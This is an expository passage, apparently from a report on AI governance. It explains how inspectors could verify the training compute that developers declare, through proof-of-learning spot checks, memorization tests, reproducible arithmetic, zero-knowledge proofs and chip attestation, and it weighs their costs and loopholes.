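In the earlier example, a developer trains a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens but declares 1 trillion. To support the false figure with a transcript, the developer must produce 1 trillion tokens of text in a definite order and a series of checkpoints that leads from random starting weights to the finished model. Unless the developer has found a way to reach the same weights with less training, training on the listed text will fail to produce at least one of those checkpoints from the one before it, and the inspector can look for that mismatch.

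The inspector can also check any part of the run without repeating the earlier parts, because a training step depends only on the current weights and running averages, the next batch and the settings. To test the 401st checkpoint, the inspector loads the 400th, trains on the batches listed between them, and compares the result with the developer's file.

### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure. They wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to help companies check training work done on other people's computers. Their method works as follows:

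1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every k steps and notes which examples went into each batch.
2. The developer also records a hash of the examples. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different code.
3. The developer encrypts the record for the inspector, then signs and publishes it with a time stamp, so that nobody can quietly change it later.
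4. The inspector checks that the starting weights look random, or that they come from an earlier model with a valid record of its own.
5. The inspector chooses some segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each one and repeats its k steps on the listed data.
6. The inspector measures the distance between the new weights and the developer's next checkpoint, and rejects the record if any distance is above a set tolerance.

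One common measure of distance is

d = √((w₁ − w₁′)² + (w₂ − w₂′)² + …)

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the developer's weights and w₁′, w₂′ are the inspector's. If two weights differ by 0.003 and 0.004 and the rest match, the distance is 0.005.

The tolerance has to allow for differences between honest repetitions. Jia and colleagues measured these differences with image-recognition networks trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps each, expressing the error as a share of the distance between two independently trained networks. For the smaller network, repeating one step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and batches gave an error of 0.955, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained network would.

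An inspector therefore can't repeat a whole run and expect to recognize the result. Repeating short segments works much better because the small differences have less time to grow. Even with only one checkpoint per epoch, the error stayed well below the distance between unrelated networks.

The check on the starting weights was also sensitive. A statistical test rejected the weights as non-random after an average of seven training steps for the smaller network and one for the larger, when both still performed barely better than guessing. A developer who claimed that a finished model was its own random starting point would fail this test.

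Jia and colleagues discuss choosing segments at random, but their detailed procedure picks the segments in each epoch where the weights moved furthest. They expected a faker's errors to be easier to see there. An inspector can combine the two approaches, which seems wise because they have different strengths.

### What a spot check costs and catches

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, which gives 1,000 segments. If a share f of them is false and the inspector re-runs n segments chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

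1 − (1 − f)^n

The formula assumes that a false segment always fails when the inspector repeats it. It slightly understates the chance of detection, because an inspector would not check the same segment twice.

| Segments re-run | Share of the run's compute | Chance of detection if 1 in 1,000 is false | If 1 in 100 is false | If 1 in 10 is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 2% | 18% | 88% |
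| 100 | 10% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 30% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A developer hiding 14 trillion of 15 trillion training tokens would find it hard to exploit the low detection rates on the left-hand side of this table. If the hidden training is spread over the whole run, nearly every segment of the record is false, and a handful of checks will find one. If it is concentrated in a few segments, the weights will probably change unusually far in those segments, so an inspector who also checks the segments with the largest changes will examine them. Small amounts of hidden training in a few segments are much more likely to escape detection.

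Re-running even 2% of a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the estimated compute for pre-training Llama 3 8B. Checkpoints can also need a lot of storage. Storing the weights and two running averages takes 12 bytes per weight in total. At that size, each checkpoint of an 8-billion-weight model takes up 96 gigabytes, and 1,000 of them take up 96 terabytes. Shavit expects a single checkpoint of a large model to require terabytes.

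*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to keep fewer files. At the end of each epoch, the developer combines the hashes of that epoch's checkpoints into one short code and publishes it. A random number generated after publication, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, determines which segments the inspector will check, so the developer cannot prepare honest records for only those segments. The developer keeps the files for the chosen segments and deletes the rest. Large language models are often trained on most of their text only once, so their developers would have to do this more than once an epoch.

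The inspector may also need to see far more data than the size of the sample suggests. If the inspector repeats a tenth of every epoch, each example has a 10% chance of appearing in the sample in each epoch. After 200 epochs, the chance that it has appeared at least once is 1 − 0.9^200, or almost 100%. For a language model trained on each text once, the inspector would see only a tenth of the data.

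Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record should take at least as much work as training the model. Researchers have since fooled published proof-of-learning schemes with false records that took little work to make, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024).

### When the developer knows the true run

Proof of learning was designed to stop someone who has a model's final weights but not its training record, and who wants to avoid repeating the training. A developer hiding compute is harder to stop, because it has the true record to work from and is not trying to save compute.

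Shavit defines a stricter goal for this case, which he calls proof of training transcript. The inspector should accept a true transcript with high probability and reject any that differs substantially from it in data or settings. A good method has a small J, the most computing time the inspector needs, and an enormous F, the least computing time a faker would need to succeed.

For example, suppose a treaty limits training to 10^26 FLOP and a state uses 3 × 10^26. A method for which F equals the compute used in the original run would be enough to settle who owns a model, but it would not stop this state. The state could do the forbidden training, use another 3 × 10^26 FLOP to make a false record, and still benefit overall. F needs to be more compute than the state could obtain, however valuable the model is.

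Nobody has yet proved that a practical method meets this standard. Shavit thought such a method might be far off, but he proposed several conditions that would make a training record harder to fake.

One condition is that developers generate the starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known program. An inspector can run the same program and check every weight, which is a much stricter test than whether the weights look random. This requirement also stops a developer from dividing one long run into several short ones and claiming that each started from fresh weights.

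Shavit would also have the developer log a hash of the settings and training batches before the run begins, which commits the developer to them. The developer does not yet know which weights the training will produce, so it is hard to choose false data that would lead to them. After the run, the inspector recalculates the hash from the files and checks that it matches the logged one.

This is harder to arrange for reinforcement learning, because the training data includes the model's own attempts, which do not exist when the run begins. Shavit had no obvious solution. The problem has become more important since 2023, because some developers now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

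Hashes also help protect trade secrets. The developer can first hand over only hashes of the transcript, without the data or weights. Later, both sides load the full files into a computing cluster that they both trust and that has no outside connection. The software there checks the files against the hashes, reruns the selected segments and reports only whether the transcript passed.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this arrangement could let inspectors check practically every property of a run, including the network's design and data. Writing the software may be easier than building a cluster that rival states both trust and that can reproduce training done on a developer's own hardware.

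Inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity, so the developer must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face. A state might still risk submitting a false transcript if it thought it had found a way around the known tests.

In Shavit's full plan, chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they hold in memory, and the developer must produce a transcript that explains each copy an inspector finds. A chip normally holds only part of a large model, so without a matching transcript, he writes, an inspector cannot tell whether the weights came from a large training run or a small one. He would therefore also require a transcript for a small run whenever inspectors sample a chip used for it. This makes the burden on honest developers considerably heavier than a rule about large models might suggest.

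### Testing whether a model trained on the declared text

To audit every training run by repeating it in full, a government would need as much compute as all AI developers together use for training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) make this point in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* and propose a test that takes less compute, which an inspector can apply to every segment. Like the test of whether one model descends from another, it works because a language model remembers text it was trained on recently better than text from earlier in training.

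They measure memorization as

M = average loss on held-out texts − loss on the declared text

The held-out texts are similar texts that the developer kept out of training. If a model has an average loss of 3.0 on those and 2.9 on a declared text, M is 0.1. A higher value suggests that the model was trained on the declared text.

Researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps, on about 8.8 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Memorization of the text used in each 1,000-step segment was strongest at the checkpoint saved right after that segment, then slowly faded. Invented checkpoints that don't come from training on the declared text lack this pattern. The pattern also appeared in Pythia models, and was clearer with 1 billion weights than with 70 million.

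The inspector needs to test only a small sample of the text. With a 1% sample of each segment, the new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the training itself.

Choi and colleagues also used memorization to put an upper limit on how much of the declared text a developer had skipped. Suppose the inspector measures how much M rises for each text over a segment, and finds the level that 10% of the held-out texts fall below. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below that level too. If only 2% of the declared texts do, the developer can have skipped at most about 20% of them, because 10% of 20% is 2%.

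In experiments, the test consistently distinguished honest training from training that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's declared text. It could therefore expose a company that exaggerated how much training it had done.

A developer trying to stay below a compute limit has the opposite motive, to train on more text than it declares. Choi and colleagues tested this by adding to one segment either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more text in the form of computer code. The memorization test detected neither addition, because the model had trained on all the declared text and an inspector can't test its memory of undisclosed text.

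The weights moved further than usual during the altered segments, and re-running those segments exposed the extra training. But Choi and colleagues warn that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The test that takes little compute is a useful check on a transcript, but verifying compliance with a compute limit depends mainly on re-running segments.

They also strengthened the rule about random seeds by tying the seed to the data. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, adds a short number of its own choice and hashes the combination. The result is the seed that sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character anywhere in the dataset changes the seed and therefore the order. A developer looking for a convenient order can do no better than try one seed after another.

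If new data arrive during a run, the developer can calculate a new seed for each large batch. This does not work for reinforcement learning, for the same reason that advance commitments do not. Memorization also seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, so the test may be least sensitive then.

### Why different chips give different weights

An exact match between the developer's weights and the inspector's would be better evidence than a close one, because it would leave no tolerance for a dishonest developer to exploit. But computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer.

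The largest number in one common 16-bit format is 65,504. Suppose a chip adds 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in this format. If it starts with the first two, it gets 0 and then 1. If it starts with −65,504 and 1, it should get −65,503, but the format can't represent that number, so the chip rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0 instead of 1.

Different chips split large sums differently to save time, so they add numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two lists of four numbers. An Nvidia A100 multiplies them together and gets the correct answer, 0.0020, while a newer L40S gets 0. Training feeds each result into the next calculation, so small differences can spread through the whole network.

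*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to make different chips produce identical results. The developer and auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each operation, such as a layer of the network. Rounding removes the digits where most differences between chips occur.

Rounding alone fails when a result is almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. With whole numbers, for example, if one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, the first rounds to 2 and the second to 3. The developer logs the direction of rounding in such cases, and the auditor follows the log when their results would otherwise disagree.

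They tested this on three types of Nvidia chip by training an image-recognition network with 23 million weights and fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The final weights matched exactly for every pair of chip types. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step.

Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. For GPT-2, the log took 18 to 22 megabytes per step, less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the weights at every step. But each step covered only 512 tokens. If the log grows in proportion to the number of tokens, a log of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about 300 terabytes, for a model hundreds of times smaller than those that treaties would target.

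When rerunning the same training gives exactly the same weights, the two sides can compare hashes instead of whole checkpoints and quickly find where they first disagree. They start with the checkpoint in the middle of the run, then keep halving the search, moving later if the hashes match and earlier if they don't. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons identify the first false segment. A judge then needs to repeat only that segment to decide who is right.

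In this scheme, the auditor repeats the entire run before starting the comparison. That is reasonable when a customer suspects a training service of cheating, since the auditor works only when there is a complaint. An inspector checking every large model would have to combine exact matching with spot checks.

The extra work can also fall mostly on the inspector. Badash and colleagues worked out exactly how several types of Nvidia chip round and add numbers when they multiply matrices, then reproduced the chips' results on an ordinary processor. The results matched in every test, including those that multiplied matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The developer does not have to change how the original calculation runs, and the inspector only has to know which chip performed it.

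The method would be attractive in a treaty because the developer would have to do so little, although the inspector would have to do the calculation on much slower hardware. Matrix multiplication is also only part of a training run. The software must still add up results from many chips in a known order, which is harder with thousands of chips.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) instead puts the burden on the developer. Its developers trained a language model with software that gives identical results on ordinary processors and on Nvidia and Apple chips. They published the training data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat any step on a home computer and check for an exact match. The core matrix operations ran several times more slowly than in standard software. Partly for that reason, the developers trained their model on about a tenth as many tokens as a comparable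 open model, and it performed worse.

That is a serious drawback for a company competing to build the best model. *OVIG* (2026) therefore describes exact repetition as difficult to use in highly optimized training, and returns to allowing a tolerance. It compares the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights, and accepts differences of the size seen in honest runs.

### Checking the run as it happens

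An inspector who arrives after training has to rely on records the developer chose to keep. Liu and Sharma instead build the record during the run, with a signed entry for every training step. Each entry contains a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. The fingerprint at the end of one step must match the one at the start of the next, so an undeclared update between steps will cause a mismatch.

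The software also repeats a random 1% of the steps during the run. If a developer alters 300 steps, the chance that the software checks at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This makes the method much better than a memorization test at finding added data, as the tests confirmed.

Liu and Sharma tried the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, recording every step made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

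The weak point of the practical version is that the checking takes place on the developer's own machine. A disguised program there signs the entries, and the system is secure only if the developer cannot alter or imitate that program. This may be enough for researchers who want others to trust their results, the main use Liu and Sharma have in mind, but a state with skilled hackers and unlimited access to the machine is a much more serious threat.

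Other designs move the repeated calculations to hardware the inspector trusts. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) repeats sampled blocks of a calculation inside a protected area of a processor and accepts small numerical differences. Each block can be checked separately, so several machines can share the work. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with fine-tuning, uses sealed records of the loss and the size of each weight update to decide which parts to repeat.

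*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a design in which the two sides rely on repeated calculations and cross-checks until cryptographic proofs become practical. These proofs could confirm facts about a run without revealing its data. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could work for the largest models.

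All of these experiments are far smaller than the runs that laws and treaties would cover. By the 6ND formula, Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and California's threshold is about 15 million times higher. The run behind *OPEN-1B* was hundreds of times larger than the GPT-2 run, but still tens of thousands of times below the threshold. The arithmetic of spot checks is the same at any size, but nobody has publicly solved the engineering problem of reproducing the calculations of a hundred thousand chips, some of which fail during the run.

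### Compute that a valid transcript leaves out

Even a perfect match shows only that the declared steps produce the declared weights. The transcript can leave out other computation the developer did, such as abandoned branches, failed experiments and data preparation, because none of it is needed to reproduce the final model.

The omission can be large in reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, a model wrote G tokens of attempts and the developer trained on a quarter of them, for a total of 3.5NG FLOP. If the transcript contains only the attempts used for training, an inspector who repeats the weight updates will count 1.5NG FLOP, or 43% of the total. A rule could require developers to record every attempt, and an inspector could repeat some of those as well. But if a developer left out the rejected attempts, every checkpoint in the transcript could still match.

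A model trained from another model's weights needs a longer record. Jia and colleagues would require a valid transcript for the starting model, another for the model it came from, and so on back to random weights. If a company starts from a downloaded model whose developer kept no transcript, the inspector can verify only the compute the company added.

A complete transcript for one model also provides no information about other models. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Running for 100 days at 40% of that speed, the chips can perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The developer presents a flawless transcript for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below a treaty limit of 10^26. The transcript accounts for a little over half of the compute available. The developer could have used the rest to train a second model with nearly as much compute,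 or to continue training the first one in secret.

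## Cryptographic proofs of training

To repeat part of a training run, an inspector needs the weights and the data, or a computing cluster that both sides trust to handle them. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that requirement by letting a developer convince an inspector that a statement about secret data is true, such as "this run used less than 10^26 FLOP", without revealing the data. Such proofs work for small calculations, but nobody has yet produced one for the full training of a large language model. The most detailed plan for one is the June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang.

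### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A common illustration of a zero-knowledge proof uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a color-blind inspector. The inspector hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can see the colors can always answer correctly. Someone who can't has a 50% chance of guessing right each time, and about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the inspector is almost certain that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

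Proofs about computer programs also rely on questions the developer can't predict. Software first turns the calculation into a large set of equations, and the developer then proves that it has secret numbers that satisfy all of them. Checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*), but producing it takes far longer than the original calculation.

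Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and an inspector can use random numbers to check a product with much less computation than calculating it would take. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The inspector picks a random vector, such as r = (1, 2). B × r is (17, 23), and multiplying A by that gives (63, 143). C × r is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, C × r would be (63, 145) and the claim would fail. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this check, called Freivalds' algorithm, takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than calculating the product. The inspector sees the matrices, so this isn't a zero-knowledge proof, but proof systems use related methods on hidden numbers.

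### Fixing a large record with a short code

A proof about the training data establishes little if the developer can choose the data afterwards. The developer therefore first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the data without revealing them. An ordinary hash of the whole dataset would do this, but the inspector would need the whole dataset to check any part of it.

A Merkle tree solves that problem. The developer cuts the record into pieces and hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. The developer repeats this until a single hash remains, called the Merkle root, and publishes it. Changing any piece would change the root.

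Suppose the record has eight pieces and the inspector asks for piece 3. The developer supplies that piece and the hashes of piece 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. The inspector uses these to recompute the root of the tree and checks that it matches the published root. Checking one piece of a record with a billion pieces takes only about 30 supplied hashes. The developer can also run this check inside a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a number belongs to the record without disclosing it.

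### Why earlier systems don't reach large training runs

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues) defined what a private proof of training should guarantee and found that general-purpose proof systems would be impractically slow. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented a faster system, Kaizen. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen still takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that pace, proving 300,000 steps, the number used to train the original transformer, would take more than eight years.

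Later systems handle larger models, but mostly prove that a finished model produced a given output. The table gives figures reported by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | Running a finished model | 81 million weights | About an hour |
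| zkLLM | One forward pass | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion weights | About 4 minutes |
| Attestable | Running a finished model | 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second |

Arithmetic is one obstacle to proving training. Most proof systems use exact arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, but AI chips round their results. Existing systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove the converted calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this conversion for running a finished model but not for training, where the aim is to prove what the chips did. Over a whole training run, the converted calculation would produce different weights from those in the developer's file.

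The other obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. Xia and colleagues found that proving one layer of a model with 7 billion weights took 249 to 341 times as long as running that layer. For a LoRA fine-tuning step, the factor was between 5,000 and 11,000. Such a step leaves nearly all the weights unchanged, but a proof has to account for every intermediate value as well as the weights. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated the overhead for training at about 500,000 times. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

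Attestable, the fastest system in the table, works directly with 8-bit integers. If developers trained in such a format, the proof could use the same arithmetic as the chips. But no leading model is known to have been pre-trained entirely this way.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how well a model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to a finished model, the inspector then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proving time doesn't depend on the length of training because the proof covers only the finished model. This could support a rule about what models can do, but it doesn't show how many FLOPs were used in training.

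### The 2026 design

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the earlier estimates are based on the wrong approach. Their design records the whole training run in short commitments and proves only a random sample of it. They calculated the resources it would need for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights and 126 layers, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

Before training, the developer publishes

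h = H( H(specification) ∥ root(data) ∥ root(initial weights) )

where H is a hash and ∥ means joining the codes end to end. The specification describes one complete training step, including the layer sizes, number formats, order of additions and choice of data. It stays secret, and the inspector sees only its hash. The inspector then picks random examples from the committed data. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification, which ties the commitment to a real calculation.

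During training, the developer calculates a Merkle root for each of six sets of numbers in every layer, including the layer's input and output. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 756 roots per step, covering about 35 gigabytes. The developer links each step's roots to the earlier ones in a chain of hashes, so changing an early step would change every later link.

A developer could still invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. The design therefore adds an independent network tap that hashes the data passing between machines, and the developer's record has to match those hashes.

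The inspector also chooses a secret random number before training and publishes a commitment to it. Once the record is frozen, the inspector reveals the number, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check. As in *SciCheck*, the developer learns what will be checked too late to prepare for it, and the inspector can't change the selection afterwards.

To answer a challenge, the developer reloads the weights from the chosen step, repeats the calculation and feeds the results to a small checking program. This program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves it ran a program correctly. The checker confirms that the supplied numbers match the published roots, then recalculates only selected entries of each matrix product.

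The checker represents each of the chip's numbers by three whole numbers, for its sign, size and digits. The rules for rounding then become equations between whole numbers, about 90 of them for each multiplication and addition. This lets the developer prove the exact arithmetic the chip performed. Freivalds' algorithm would reject honest work here, because it compares two results that are computed by adding numbers in different orders and therefore round differently.

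If 1% of a matrix's entries are false and the program checks 4,605 at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is about 10^-20. Checking every entry would take roughly 100,000 times as much work.

Even then, proving one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the study's assumed training cost of $100 million. The inspector therefore has to sample steps as well as entries.

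Storage also limits what the inspector can ask for. One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy after every step would take 81 terabytes for 100 steps and 81,000 terabytes for 100,000 steps. The developer must either recreate old steps exactly from occasional checkpoints or answer challenges in stages, before deleting the saved copies.

### Enforcing a limit on FLOP

The developer can include a maximum number of FLOP in its first commitment. Every proof of a training step then includes a running total:

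F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP in step t, with F(t) ≤ limit

The secret specification determines how many FLOP each step uses. Suppose a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP has 100,000 equal steps, so that each adds 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP. If the developer had committed to a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the total would pass it at step 26,316, and the developer could not produce a valid proof of that step or any later one. The inspector would learn that the run had stayed below its limit until then, but would not learn the model's design.

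This total is only as accurate as the specification and the number of declared steps, so a developer would try to understate those. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider several ways of doing this:

- If the layers are wider than declared, the Merkle tree of the weights has the wrong shape, and one check of the initial weights can expose this.
- If there are extra layers, the recorded slopes don't match the declared network, and the machines exchange more data than they should.
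- If there are extra steps, the tap records more exchanges than the declared steps explain.
- If the developer trains on α times the declared data, Q random checks find undeclared text with probability 1 − α^−Q.

In the running example, the developer trains on 15 trillion tokens but declares 1 trillion, so α is 15 and two checks would have a 99.6% chance of catching the deception. If the developer used only 10% more data than it declared, a 99% chance of catching it would require 49 checks. Checking only the compute total would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000, far less than proving that everything else about the run was correct.

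However, the basic design fixes the initial weights without proving that they are untrained. A developer could spend 5 × 10^25 FLOP elsewhere, commit to the resulting weights as the starting point, and begin the official count at zero. The study leaves proof of where the weights came from to a later upgrade. Shavit's rule that starting weights must come from a short seed and a public program would close this gap, since the developer could prove that the committed weights match the program's output.

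A valid proof, like a valid transcript, doesn't rule out further training on machines without a tap. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* instead proposes checking a data centre's work as a whole for a property that, it argues, occurs naturally when running finished models but can't occur when training a leading model. The aim is to let an inspector rule out such training without seeing confidential information, but this check too would apply only to data centres the inspector knew about.

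### How firm the estimates are

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the evidence comes from calculations, because nobody has built the full system.

| Part of the system | Estimated added cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measurements on a 7-billion-weight model with eight chips |
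| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Projection from slower test software |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Calculation |
| Proving sampled work | About 0.33% | Calculation for 10,610 challenges, ten of them full steps |

The largest overhead depends on the length of the training passages. Exact repetition added 1.6% for passages of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for 8,192, so the overhead could be higher in a stage with much longer passages. The tests also left out a common way of splitting each matrix among the chips in a server. The settings that made this method repeatable reduced the speed of communication between those chips by 64 to 89%. The study predicts a small effect on total training time and proposes new software to fix the slowdown, but hasn't tested the prediction or the software.

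The proofs cost little because they check very few steps in full. If 1% of the steps were false, checking 1,000 random steps would miss them all only about once in 23,000 attempts. But 1,000 full-step proofs would cost about $14 million, which alone exceeds the top of the 2 to 10% range. They would also have only a 1% chance of catching a single false step among 100,000. Missing one false step matters little for a compute limit, but it matters for a rule that bans even brief training on certain data.

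The estimate for recording may be optimistic, because Xia and colleagues report that a related system made training take 11 to 36% longer. That system commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later repeats samples of the computation in protected hardware. It isn't a direct test of the 2026 design, which records different values, but its slowdown was measured rather than estimated.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept that developers could deploy within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for new chips built for verification. The schedule depends on progress with 13 open problems. They single out three: finding a faster way to make attention calculations exactly repeatable, giving the inspector a reliable way to match the data on the network cables to the numbers in the developer's record, and proving a backward pass in the chips'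 own arithmetic.

The backward pass is the biggest risk. The first goal is a model with at least a million weights, 405,000 times smaller than the model used for the cost estimates. The designers say they would have to redesign the system if that goal proved impossible.

Chips occasionally make errors without any warning, and a training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B might contain 100 to 1,000 of them. A check that requires an exact match could therefore reject an honest developer's run, and a dishonest developer could blame its changes on hardware errors.

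One of the designers has since applied for funding to develop the protocols. The first goal is to prove that pre-training stayed within a FLOP limit. According to the application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), the most likely failure is finding only secure methods that need too much computation or efficient ones that are open to attack. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on repeating calculations until such proofs mature. In its design, both methods sample from records fixed in advance, so work on the recording system would be useful even if the proofs continued to need too much computation.

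### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which leaves out many of the largest recent models. In a mixture of experts, a small part of the network, the router, chooses the experts for each token as the calculation runs, so the specification can't list these choices in advance. The developer would have to commit to the choices at every step and prove that the router made them. A fixed rule would have to break ties between experts with equal scores. The traffic between machines also depends on the choices, which makes it harder to match with the record.

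Proving a training step needn't take a prohibitive amount of work, because the work depends on the number of active weights, not the total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a step of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights and 32 billion active, to take much less work to prove than a step of a dense model with a trillion weights. They give no exact figure for Kimi K2 because they haven't settled how to sample it.

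Reinforcement learning is another gap, which is large for some models. For Cursor's Composer 2.5, a proof of pre-training for the open model it was built on would cover only 15% of the total compute. In reinforcement learning, the developer can't commit in advance to the attempts the model will train on, because the model hasn't written them yet. The proposed solution is to commit to the random seeds and sampling settings instead. Together with the weights at each step, these would determine every attempt exactly, so the inspector could check that the developer hadn't replaced any.

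The scores also need checking. If a program marks the answers, as in many mathematics and coding tasks, the developer can include the program's rules in the specification. If another neural network gives the scores, that network needs its own committed training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore recommend starting with tasks that a program can mark.

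## Evidence from chips, sensors and data centres

A transcript or a cryptographic proof covers only the work that a developer declares. To find undeclared work, an inspector needs evidence from the machines, such as signed logs, power readings or a count of the chips. This evidence can also give an upper limit on training compute, which the weights can't. But the inspector has to trust the equipment that produces the evidence, and the developer owns most of that equipment.

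### What a chip can attest

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware or software about what a machine did. It depends on secure boot, which stops a chip from starting unless its basic software carries an approved signature, normally the manufacturer's. That software signs messages with a private key stored where the chip's owner shouldn't be able to read it. Anyone with the matching public key can check which chip signed a message and whether the message has been changed since.

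Some AI chips also offer Confidential Computing, a protected mode in which only an agreed program can use the data, and the chip signs the result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, reports that Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have each built a version or announced plans to. Today's best-equipped chips can therefore attest to their identity, the software they started up with, and the program that produced a particular output. An open-source tool already issues a limited certificate for such work.

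None of this gives a FLOP total. To support one, a signed log would have to contain:

- the identity of the chip and the software it was running
- hashes of the weights before and after each job, so that the inspector can connect the jobs that built one model
- the number of operations in each job, or enough detail to calculate it
- a counter that goes up with every entry and that the owner can't reset
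- the identities of the other chips that worked on the job

The counter matters because without it a developer could hide compute by deleting entries. Suppose 2,000 chips each sign 600 entries of 10^20 FLOP, totalling 1.2 × 10^26. Deleting a quarter of each chip's entries brings the total down to 9 × 10^25, below California's threshold, and every remaining signature is still valid. With a counter, the inspector can compare each chip's current count of 600 with the 450 entries the developer handed over. Listing the other chips makes it harder to add machines that keep no log.

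The log also has to describe the work correctly. A chip's memory holds numbers, and the software must identify which are weights and which are data, even if the developer has disguised them. The RAND paper lists this as an open problem.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks counting FLOP on the chip as the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals. In one design, the extra circuits would consist of 10,000 small blocks and use less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100. The security processors proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would sit in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, where they could monitor all its instructions and data and avoid counting any operation twice. Some proposals would also stop the chip when it reached a fixed total, but a rival who gained control of this mechanism could use it to shut down a country's data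 centres.

### Untrusted owners and chip makers

A chip's owner can attack it in private for years, and chips have a poor record against such attacks. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Confidential Computing and related security features of Intel and AMD. Software updates can fix some flaws, but not those in the silicon. The RAND paper calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

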